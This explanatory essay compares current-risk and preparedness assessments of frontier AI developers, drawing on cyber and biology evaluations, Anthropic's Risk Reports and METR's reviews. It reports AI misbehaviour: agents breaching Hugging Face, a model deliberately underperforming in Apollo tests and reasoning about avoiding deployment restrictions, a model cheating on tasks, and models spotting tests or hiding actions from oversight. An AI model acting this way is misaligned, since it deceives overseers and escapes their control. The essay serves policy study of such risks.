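# Current risk or preparedness: what an AI safety assessment should ask about a developer

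## The two questions an assessment can ask

An AI safety assessment is a judgement about how well a company that builds AI systems handles the dangers those systems create. Companies assess themselves, and governments, non-profit institutes and hired auditors assess them too. Assessors may examine a single model or a whole organisation. Some ask whether the company has the dangers under control today, while others ask whether it will in a year or two, when its systems can do more.

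The two questions can have different answers for the same company at the same time. Imagine a developer whose best model gives someone who wants to make a biological weapon no more help than a search engine does. Outside testers confirm this and correctly conclude that the present risk is low. But the developer expects to have a model within a year that would give real help. By then it will need filters that block dangerous answers, staff who watch for misuse, and computer security good enough to stop thieves from copying the model. Each of these takes more than a year to put in place, and the developer has started on none of them, so it is also correct to conclude that the developer is not on track. A minister who hears only one of these conclusions could respond badly, either by relaxing because the risk is low or by banning a harmless product because the company is behind.

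A *current-risk assessment* asks whether the risks from a developer's systems, as they exist and are used on a stated date, are adequately handled. A *preparedness assessment* asks whether the developer is on track to handle the risks of systems it does not yet have.

### Developers, assessors and threats

Both kinds of assessment mostly concern *frontier developers*, the companies with the most capable systems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a general-purpose system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build such systems.

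A *third-party assessor* is a person or body outside the developer that produces or reviews an assessment. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has signed agreements with four: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, the assessors get access to source code, training data, saved versions of unfinished models, and the engineers who made them.

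An assessor needs a *threat model* to know which abilities to measure. A threat model is an explicit account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and with which capabilities. In one threat model from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a novice with basic technical training uses an AI model to make a known biological or chemical weapon. For the biological case, OpenAI divides the process into five stages, from the idea through acquiring materials to release, and tests how much a model helps at each.

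A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the chance or size of a harm. A developer can guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what people do with it, or restricting access to people it trusts. The developer can also guard against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, by having people and other AI systems oversee what the model does or by limiting what the model can access.

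An AI model can pose risks before its developer releases it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates three stages: research, in which models run inside sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments); *internal deployment*, in which employees use the models for practical work; and external deployment to everyone else. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Brundage and colleagues had argued months earlier that auditors should examine the whole organisation, because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it.

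### Shlegeris's distinction

In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes that an assessor may be asking "are the current risks adequately handled" or "is this developer on track to handle risks later". This is one of several ways he finds that assessments differ.

He gives one drawback for each question. Current risks are inconsequential, and because capabilities grow so fast, they will probably stay so until shortly before they are severe. An assessor who studies only the present may therefore give little warning. An assessor of preparedness needs much stronger opinions about the future and about threat models, so the report will rest on assumptions that many readers dispute.

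OpenAI's framework of April 2025 illustrates both. OpenAI reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. It had not yet specified what safeguards would be good enough for its top capability level, Critical, and it committed to halting development of any such model until it had. An assessor who expected a Critical model in 2030 could reasonably have said that this gap was not a failure of preparedness, while one who expected it in 2026 would have wanted the work to begin at once. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named its first Critical model, less than seventeen months after publishing the framework. The reassuring finding of 2025 may have been correct, but it gave readers no information about when a Critical model would arrive.

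Shlegeris also classifies thirteen kinds of assessment. By his labels nine address the present, two address preparedness, and two address both.

The nine include tests for dangerous capabilities, attempts to get past the filters that prevent misuse, attempts to break into a company's computer systems, and Apollo Research's tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. They also include outside reviews of developers' arguments about their own models, such as METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage. A dangerous-capability test, for example, measures what an existing model can do. The tester takes a threat model, picks out the steps at which an AI system might help, builds tasks that stand in for those steps, and runs the AI model on them. OpenAI runs such tests itself, using a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and giving it the best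 available tools, so that the score approximates what a determined attacker could get out of it.

Shlegeris's preparedness category includes SaferAI's ratings of how mature a company's risk management is and a proposal from GovAI, a research institute, for third-party compliance reviews. In these reviews, an outsider with access to private evidence checks whether a developer follows its own safety policy. He does not explain why the reviews count as preparedness, but presumably it is because safety policies contain promises about models the developer has not built yet.

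The public scorecards that grade AI companies are one of the two rows marked "both". The other is the auditing scheme of Brundage and colleagues, which is also a proposal. Their auditors would verify a company's claims about its systems and also examine its security practices and how it makes safety decisions, which will affect how it treats later models too. Each audit would have one of four assurance levels. At the lowest, which the paper equates with the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out material deception by the company, but nobody can yet audit at either of the top two levels.

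Shlegeris chose these examples to illustrate his categories, so the nine-to-two split is not a survey of the field. The six rows in which the assessor only generates new facts, by testing or attacking something, all concern the present, which is unsurprising because nobody can test a model that does not exist. Of the four rows that touch on preparedness, two are proposals. The tasks that ITPro lists for OpenAI's new agreements, such as looking for gaps in OpenAI's existing alignment tests, also all concern models that the company already has or is now training.

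### Four combinations

Since either answer can come out well or badly, a developer can be in any of four positions.

| Present risk | Later risks | Release decision | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | On track | Release | Check again on a set date |
| Low | Not on track | Release this system, but hold back the next, more capable one until its safeguards exist | Demand a dated plan and attach conditions to the next system |
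| High | On track | Delay or restrict until the safeguards work | Restrict the system for now and verify the repairs |
| High | Not on track | Do not release, and limit use inside the company | Intervene against both the system and further development |

A release decision concerns one system at one time, so it depends mostly on the present risk. A developer's plans for next year do not change how safe today's model is. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is an exception. Nobody can recall them, and users may later find ways to get more out of the model than the testers did. OpenAI treats any one-time measurement of capability as a lower bound for this reason.

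A developer that poses little risk now but is not on track to be prepared for future risks puts a regulator in an awkward position. The regulator has no injured party or failed test to point to, only a forecast that the company will dispute. But this is also when the regulator has the most to gain by acting, because the developer still has time to build what is missing.

A developer can be on track and still have high present risk. This can happen when a threat appears that few people expected, or when a safeguard breaks and the company repairs it quickly. An assessor who reaches both verdicts should still want an explanation, because the present risk is evidence about how well the company prepared last time. OpenAI's account of its summer in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) comes close to this combination. The company describes a two-week pause in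 part of its training, stricter isolation of its research systems and much wider monitoring. California's attorney general, who sued the company, took a darker view. ITPro quotes him as saying that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If he is right, OpenAI belongs in the bottom row.

In that bottom row, refusing to release the model is not enough, because staff may keep using it and it may keep acting inside the company's networks.

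### Three confusions

**Current risk and everyday harm.** People often use "current risks" to mean the familiar harms of chatbots and image generators, and "future risks" to mean catastrophes. *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of the first safety policies from OpenAI and Anthropic, makes the same division. It describes such policies as limited to catastrophic risks from future systems, and leaves existing harms, such as disinformation and synthetic sexual content, to separate company policies. The division did little damage at the time, because the federation judged that the models of the day did not add to existing catastrophic risk.

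It no longer holds. According to OpenAI, Astra with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. This capability could be catastrophic and the model already exists, so whether OpenAI's safeguards contain it is a question about current risk. Severity and timing are separate, and an assessor has to state both. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer could be far below that threshold today and still sell a product that encourages self-harm, one of the social harms that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover.

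A written policy is a promise to act, so an assessment of preparedness needs other evidence that the company can and will keep it. The wording may be too vague to bind anyone. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that Anthropic's first policy called for stronger measures once a model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse, but did not define a substantial increase. The policy may also be incomplete. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, noted that the framework still lacked responses to Critical capabilities.

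Even a precise policy may not show what a developer does in practice. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had until then focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Readers of its framework could not have known this. A developer can also change its practices before writing them into policy. OpenAI tightened its controls that summer, but on 29 September it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

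The name of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework suggests that it addresses the question about the future, which is consistent with OpenAI's early ambitions. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, called for "proactive" decisions about when it is safe to proceed. The April 2025 version appears to be still in force. OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach in May, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company gave GPT-6 Cyber a Critical rating under the framework in November. OpenAI has said that it will revise the framework.

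Most of that version responds to what a model can already do. OpenAI runs automated tests on a model before deployment and sends the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and it must then have adequate safeguards before deployment. A model reaches the Critical level if it opens a new route to such harm, and it must then have safeguards during development as well. So when OpenAI reports that a model is below High, that is a finding about current risk.

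Some parts of the framework do look ahead. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards when a system "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and to treating a model that it forecasts will reach Critical with the same caution as one that has. It also studies a list of research areas, such as a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, that don't yet meet its criteria for full tracking. But the framework has no schedule that would let an outsider tell whether this work is late. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another critique, argues that the whole point of such a document is to track risks long before they become problems, and criticizes OpenAI for no longer tracking persuasion, a model's power to change what people believe.

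Defenders of threshold rules can reasonably reply that if a developer stops whenever it reaches a threshold without the required safeguards, poor preparation delays the developer but doesn't harm the public. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are some evidence that a developer will stop. But the reply holds only if the developer notices the threshold before any harm occurs, and the Hugging Face breach came weeks before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. The rule must also stay fixed. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust the safeguards it requires if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

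## Why present risk can look small until shortly before it is severe

A developer that waits for a dangerous capability to appear before it acts needs the risk to grow slowly enough for someone to notice. Shlegeris expects the risk to stay small until late, but he states this in one sentence without explaining it. For his claim to be true, capability must grow fast, and danger must also rise sharply with capability.

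### A formula for the risk

Suppose that someone tries to cause a particular harm with the help of an AI system. Let C be the system's capability, measured on a scale that suits the threat, such as the length of the hacking tasks it can complete. Let T be the *danger threshold*, the level of capability at which the threat model becomes feasible if safeguards fail. One simple formula for the chance p that the attempt succeeds is:

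p = 1 / (1 + (T/C)^k)

When C equals T, the chance is 50%. The number k sets how steeply the chance rises on the way there. If C has a *doubling time* of four months, meaning that it doubles every four months, the formula gives these chances:

| Months before the threshold | C as a share of T | Chance of success, k = 4 | Chance of success, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4% | 0.0004% | 4% |
| 12 | 13% | 0.02% | 11% |
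| 6 | 35% | 1.5% | 26% |
| 3 | 59% | 11% | 37% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

With k = 4, an assessor who examines the system a year before the threshold finds a chance of about one in 4,000 and can accurately report that it is tiny. By the next annual assessment, the chance is 50%. With k = 1, the assessor would have found a chance of 11% at the first assessment, which is hard to overlook.

This follows from the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal (C/T)^k, so their doubling time is that of C divided by k. They double every month when k is 4 and every four months when k is 1. Going from a 1% chance to a 50% chance takes between six and seven doublings, which is less than seven months on the steep curve and more than two years on the gentle one.

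Whether seven months is enough depends on the *lead time*, the time between deciding that a system needs a safeguard and having it working. A developer can probably adjust a filter in seven months, but may not be able to rebuild its computer security.

The values of k here are illustrative, and the formula covers only a single attempt. If criminals make 4,000 attempts at one-in-4,000 odds, they should expect about one success. Society can absorb a stolen payroll, but even a few attempts at those odds are alarming if success means a pandemic. An assessor who calls a risk inconsequential is therefore also judging how many people will try and how much harm one success would do.

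### What makes the curve steep or gentle

When a harm requires many steps in a row, a modest improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing them all. Suppose that an attack on a company's network takes 32 steps, that one failure ends it, and that each step succeeds or fails independently. An AI agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete fewer than one attack in a thousand. At 95% it completes about one in five, and at 99% nearly three in four. Scores for each step would show an already good agent getting somewhat better, but an evaluator who counted only finished attacks would see almost none and then a jump.

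Safeguards can have a similar effect. A defence that stops every attack an amateur can devise keeps the success rate near zero until an AI model can devise better attacks, after which the defence may stop very little.

Retries make the curve gentler, because an attacker who can repeat a failed step doesn't need to get it right the first time. Human help also makes it gentler, because an AI system that can do only half the steps is already useful to a skilled criminal who can do the rest.

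Targets also become vulnerable at different levels of capability. A small firm with unpatched software is vulnerable long before a bank is. The damage to each target may rise steeply as capability passes its threshold, but if the thresholds are spread out, total damage rises gradually. The value of k therefore depends on the attackers and defenders as well as on the AI system, and one system can be on a steep curve for one harm and a gentle curve for another.

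### Hacking: steady scores, sudden completions

The best evidence for late, fast change comes from cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average rose by less than 40% while complete takeovers went from none to 3 in 10, much as one would expect when a takeover requires every step in a long chain.

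Progress continued between versions of the same model. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. The version AISI tested in April had never finished "Cooling Tower".

Neither network had active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In terms of the formula, the model had reached the threshold for an easy target, but the tests did not measure how far it was from the threshold for a hard one.

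AISI also revised its estimate of how fast capability was growing. It measures the length of the hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI does not yet know whether they mark a new, faster one. With k = 4, the November figure would give an assessor about 13 months between a 1% chance and a 50% chance, and the February figure less than 8, so the revision alone would have removed about five months of warning for anyone who had planned around the November estimate.

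The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. But AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completes all six every time. AISI can therefore tell that the newest models are above the old trend, but not by how much.

OpenAI's ratings also changed quickly. In its November 2025 *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, OpenAI judged the model very capable at hacking but below its High level, and expected capability to keep increasing rapidly. It reached the same conclusion about a successor in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*. OpenAI treated a model as High for the first time on 5 February 2026, and rated Astra Critical less than seven months later, on 1 September.

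In February, OpenAI's cyber risk rating changed more abruptly than its models' abilities did. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), every past cyber incident that caused the kinds of severe harm OpenAI worries about required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. OpenAI tests each skill and considers a model for the High level only if it passes all three tests. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to do so. It only matched its predecessor at finding exploits, and its consistency score rose from 87% to 90%. Its large gain was in automation, where it solved 80% of the simulated network scenarios, up from 53%. Because a model must pass all three tests, uneven progress can lead to a sudden change of rating.

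OpenAI also had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level, but applied the label as a precaution because it could not rule that level out. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. If the model was below High, the climb from High to Critical took less than seven months.

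On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI wrote that tests of Astra "over the past few days", together with expert assessments, had led it to conclude the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level, its top rating. In the weeks that followed, OpenAI had experts try Astra against a hardened web browser. The model found previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI had expected strong growth since November, but the direct evidence for a Critical rating arrived within a month.

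Progress looks smoother on measures that combine many tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, merges scores from different benchmarks into a single scale called the Capabilities Index. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), it applied a version of this method to about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found a roughly straight upward line since early 2025. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the line, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). Someone who had extended the line would have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview around November 2026 instead of April.

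This steadiness is evidence against the idea that dangerous capabilities appear suddenly. It is weaker evidence against Shlegeris's argument, because the formula assumes perfectly steady growth in C and still produces a late rise in risk when k is high. On the steep curve, being seven months ahead of trend raises the chance of success from below 1% to about 50%.

An attacker must find a flaw in a piece of software and then develop a way to exploit it. Epoch AI judges that earlier AI systems were already very good at finding flaws, but that Mythos Preview was a large advance in developing exploits. The lead maintainer of curl, a heavily audited code library, saw no evidence that the model found more flaws than previous tools had. The advance in developing exploits would explain a sudden gain in complete attacks, since finding flaws is of limited use to an attacker who cannot exploit them.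 Mythos Preview completed 29% of its runs on CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.3-Codex had scored zero in February.

### Biology: the claims changed before the outcomes

In biology, developers' claims about their models changed quickly, as Zach Stein-Perlman of the blog AI Lab Watch describes in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025). A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, or because safeguards contain the capabilities it has. Until the spring of 2025, the leading companies made the first argument about biological weapons. Anthropic switched to the second with Claude Opus 4 in May, OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent in July, and Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August. xAI released Grok 4 in July but announced only in August that the model might have dangerous capabilities and needed safeguards.

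So within about three months, four companies dropped the conclusion that their systems could not help much with a biological weapon. xAI did so after its model was already on sale. But the change was sudden partly because of what the companies had claimed before. Stein-Perlman argues that they had never shown that the previous generation of models lacked dangerous capabilities. The new position was also tentative. As Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the companies could neither prove that their models posed a risk nor rule it out. OpenAI had also given some warning in June 2025, a month before ChatGPT Agent, when it published the steps it was taking as its models approached the High level in biology.

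*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the same summer that measured how much such models helped people in a laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned about half to use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, while the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

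This result makes it harder to believe that the real danger from novices jumped in the summer of 2025. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and forecasters they surveyed had expected 27% and 12%. The participants did not find the models especially useful, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

However, the details fit a steep curve as well as a gentle one. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the AI group got through 21 of them. People with AI kept cells alive more often (69% against 55%), though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical one by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. An observer of AISI's simulated network would also have seen more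 progress along the chain without more completions before the first model finished it.

The trial was too small to settle this. With so few completions, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also more than a year old, and the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The reasons people failed are more informative about what comes next. Some obstacles were physical. Better AI models may not teach novices to handle cells much faster, which would keep the curve gentle or push the threshold further away. Other obstacles were the models' mistakes. In the DNA assembly task, the models often generated wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a later model might not. An assessor who wanted to know how steep the curve is would repeat the trial with newer models and check first whether they still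 made these mistakes.

AISI has found much larger effects on written work. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI than with the internet alone. This finding and the results of Hong and colleagues can both be true, because writing a protocol is an early part of the chain. A test of planning and a test of laboratory work can therefore give an assessor very different impressions of the same risk.

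### Which threats give warning

Stein-Perlman is less worried than Shlegeris about misuse through a company's own service. He considers it a relatively small problem, partly because he expects everyone to notice that misuse is serious before it becomes catastrophic. In the worst case, he writes, companies can just stop deploying their models widely. This argument holds only if small harms come before large ones and the company can withdraw the model.

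Ordinary cybercrime satisfies the first condition. Many criminals of varying skill attack many targets with varying protection, so losses should grow over months or years as AI systems improve, and police, insurers and security companies would see the growth. Here Shlegeris's claim is probably wrong, and evidence about present harm is a usable warning. The second condition fails more easily, because withdrawing the service no longer stops the misuse once someone steals a model's weights or the developer publishes them. Stein-Perlman himself ranks stolen weights and misaligned models as much larger problems, and thinks companies are much less on track to handle them.

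Autonomous AI attacks on well-defended systems fit the claim better, because they require a long chain of steps and strong defences stop every attacker below a certain level of skill. AISI's completions and OpenAI's ratings both changed within months. Developers and governments had some warning from measurements of partial progress and from trend lines, but very little from actual harm. Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests and launched without causing a catastrophe. This is reassuring about how often people attempt such attacks and how well safeguards work, but it is weak evidence of how close the capability is.

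A novice trying to build a biological weapon must complete many steps, so the chance of success may rise late, but the need for practical laboratory skill may also make it rise slowly. The size of the potential harm matters more here than how the chance of success rises. A failed attempt may never become public, and the first successful one could be catastrophic, so counting past incidents would give an assessor almost no warning. Laboratory trials can give some warning if they measure intermediate steps and use recent models.

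The claim is most plausible for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a system would have to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and block countermeasures, combining these abilities in sequence over a long period. In February 2026, the report judged this to be beyond current systems and noted that experts disagree about whether loss of control will ever happen. If it can happen, the need to combine so many abilities suggests that the risk would stay low and then rise sharply.

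Smaller failures, like the breach of Hugging Face, might still happen along the way. But a misaligned system that was good at hiding would produce fewer of them as it became more dangerous, and its test results could mislead as well. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI disclosed that, in Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its capabilities and in some cases reasoned explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. An assessor who measures capability from such answers will underestimate how close the system is to the threshold.

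## Assessing whether risks are handled now

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, took two precautions against deliberate underperformance when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that an AI system checked GPT-5's reasoning for signs of this, and that OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. METR concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, although the same review found that the model had cheated on many tasks.

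Precautions like these make a measurement of one model on one date more trustworthy, but an assessor needs several more steps to judge from it whether the risk is adequately handled.

### From scope to conclusion

The assessor begins by choosing a date and listing the models and uses that the assessment covers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, each Risk Report has a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. Even a gap that short can matter, because a developer may release a new model in the meantime. Anthropic's August 2026 report described its models as of 15 July, and the company released another, Claude Opus 5, before the report came out on 14 August.

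Assessors can overlook a model's uses more easily than the model itself. A developer may offer the same model to the public behind filters, to its own engineers with fewer restrictions, and to contractors who help train it. A finding about the public service doesn't cover use by the engineers or contractors.

Readers also need to know what a count of incidents covers. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. In a follow-up letter, the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which period, models and kinds of test the runs covered, and whether these were the only incidents. Without those answers, an outsider cannot tell whether three is the total or only the number found in one part of the records.

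The assessment should next ask what the developer's threat model covers and what it leaves out. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on sabotage considered harms that result largely from a model's own actions and set aside those in which malicious people play a central role. These two kinds of harm require different evidence. An assessor judges the risk of sabotage by studying how the model behaves when it has the chance to sabotage its developer, and the risk of criminal misuse by trying to get past the filters.

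The assessor then chooses between the two arguments that companies have made about biological weapons: that the model lacks the necessary capability, or that safeguards contain it. If the threat has several essential steps, the first argument only requires showing that there is one step attackers cannot complete even with the model's help. This argument still holds if every safeguard fails or a thief steals the weights. But it depends on testers having tried hard enough to bring out the capability, and it may not hold for a better model.

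A developer that relies on safeguards can use a model that would otherwise be too dangerous, but it has to show that the safeguards work for every way of accessing the model and against attackers who adapt. For misalignment, the developer can also argue that the model has no inclination to do harm. Anthropic's own argument about misalignment may at first rely heavily on what its models cannot do. As that becomes harder to defend, Anthropic expects to need monitoring, access restrictions, and evidence about the models' inclinations.

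The evidence to gather depends on whether the assessor wants to show that a dangerous capability is absent or that safeguards suffice. Tests for the capability can support the first claim. For the second, the assessor will try to get past the safeguards, check the logs to see whether they were running, and find out how quickly staff responded to alarms.

Assessors should conclude only what their evidence supports. For an imaginary model, the conclusion might read, "On 1 March, with the filters then in use, the public version of this model did not significantly help novices to make known pathogens. We did not examine internal use or stolen weights." A regulator worried about theft would then know to ask for another assessment.

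### One model at release, or a whole company at intervals

Most assessments examine a single model when its developer releases it. At that point, the developer is about to make a decision that the findings could change, and the tester has a specific system to examine. This timing suits assessments of misuse by the public, which mostly begins when the public gets access.

Assessing models at release suits misalignment less well, because a misaligned model could do damage inside the company before then. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, note that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. How much harm a misaligned model could do in six weeks depends on which systems it can reach, what the company monitors and how quickly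 staff investigate. These facts about the company may stay the same from one model to the next. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR therefore considers assessing companies periodically much more promising for misalignment than assessing single models at release.

But a schedule leaves gaps between assessments. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it grows by a factor of about 2.4 in the six months that Anthropic's policy allows between Risk Reports. Anthropic tries to fill the gaps with extra analyses of individual models. It must publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

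Because the 30 days start at that determination, Anthropic's staff may use an internal model for weeks before anyone outside can read about its risks. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a stricter rule. Whenever a developer deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report and argue that the model is safe. They designed their guide to satisfy California's and New York's AI safety laws and the EU's code of practice, all of which call for reports on internal use.

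### What Anthropic's Risk Reports contain

Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in February 2026, along with the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for its future safety work. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models, plus any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of earlier models.

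For each threat model, Anthropic describes its evidence and safeguards and estimates the risk that remains. It then explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must also disclose noteworthy changes to its safeguards and noteworthy departures from what the previous report described. These are self-assessments, because the final judgement is made by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy.

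The August 2026 report covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI systems that automate research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. This is reasonable, since a risk estimate should include the chance that the argument behind it is wrong.

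The argument divides misalignment into three kinds and breaks down the risk from each kind into three factors:

risk = p × h × u

Here p is the chance that this kind of misalignment occurs, h is the expected catastrophic harm if it does, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The total risk is the sum over the three kinds. Anthropic claims the following about each:

| Kind of misalignment | Before safeguards | Effect of safeguards |
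|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown, severe, and present across many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown, severe, and limited to certain situations | Expected harm is low, but Anthropic is less confident | Likely to prevent a catastrophe |

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts it is useful, because he doesn't know how anyone would measure the factors. He also disputes the claim about safeguards in the middle row, arguing that if misalignment of that kind exists, Anthropic has failed to notice it and so is unlikely to have prevented harm from it.

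Most of the claims in the table depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight without being detected. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

The formula shows why, since any error about covert capabilities would affect both p and u. As an invented example, suppose p is 1% and u is 10% for models that cannot hide what they are doing. If models can hide it, the absence of warning signs is no longer reassuring, so p should be higher. Safeguards that rely on catching misbehaviour may also fail, so u should be higher too. Raising p to 20% and u to 90% would multiply the risk by 180. Anthropic's evidence for the claim comes largely from tests in which models were poor at reasoning secretly and disguising their actions, but a model with strong covert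 capabilities might recognise such tests.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also "less confident" in its capabilities assessment "than we were in prior risk reports", because its most concrete tests no longer register gains. Model 2 is an internal model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. It is about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, a lead that Mowshowitz equates to roughly a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The two measures give quite different impressions of Model 2, which had not gone through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a release.

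A further difficulty is that Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors, and it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The August report acknowledges that Anthropic's models may significantly help such actors but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about. That may well be true, but a finding that the threshold has not been reached no longer means what it meant in February.

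### What METR accepted and disputed

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has withheld so much from its public report that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at Anthropic, may also request a review, but The Next Web reported in August that the trust had not done so.

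METR reviewed an Anthropic assessment in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it access to models and free usage.

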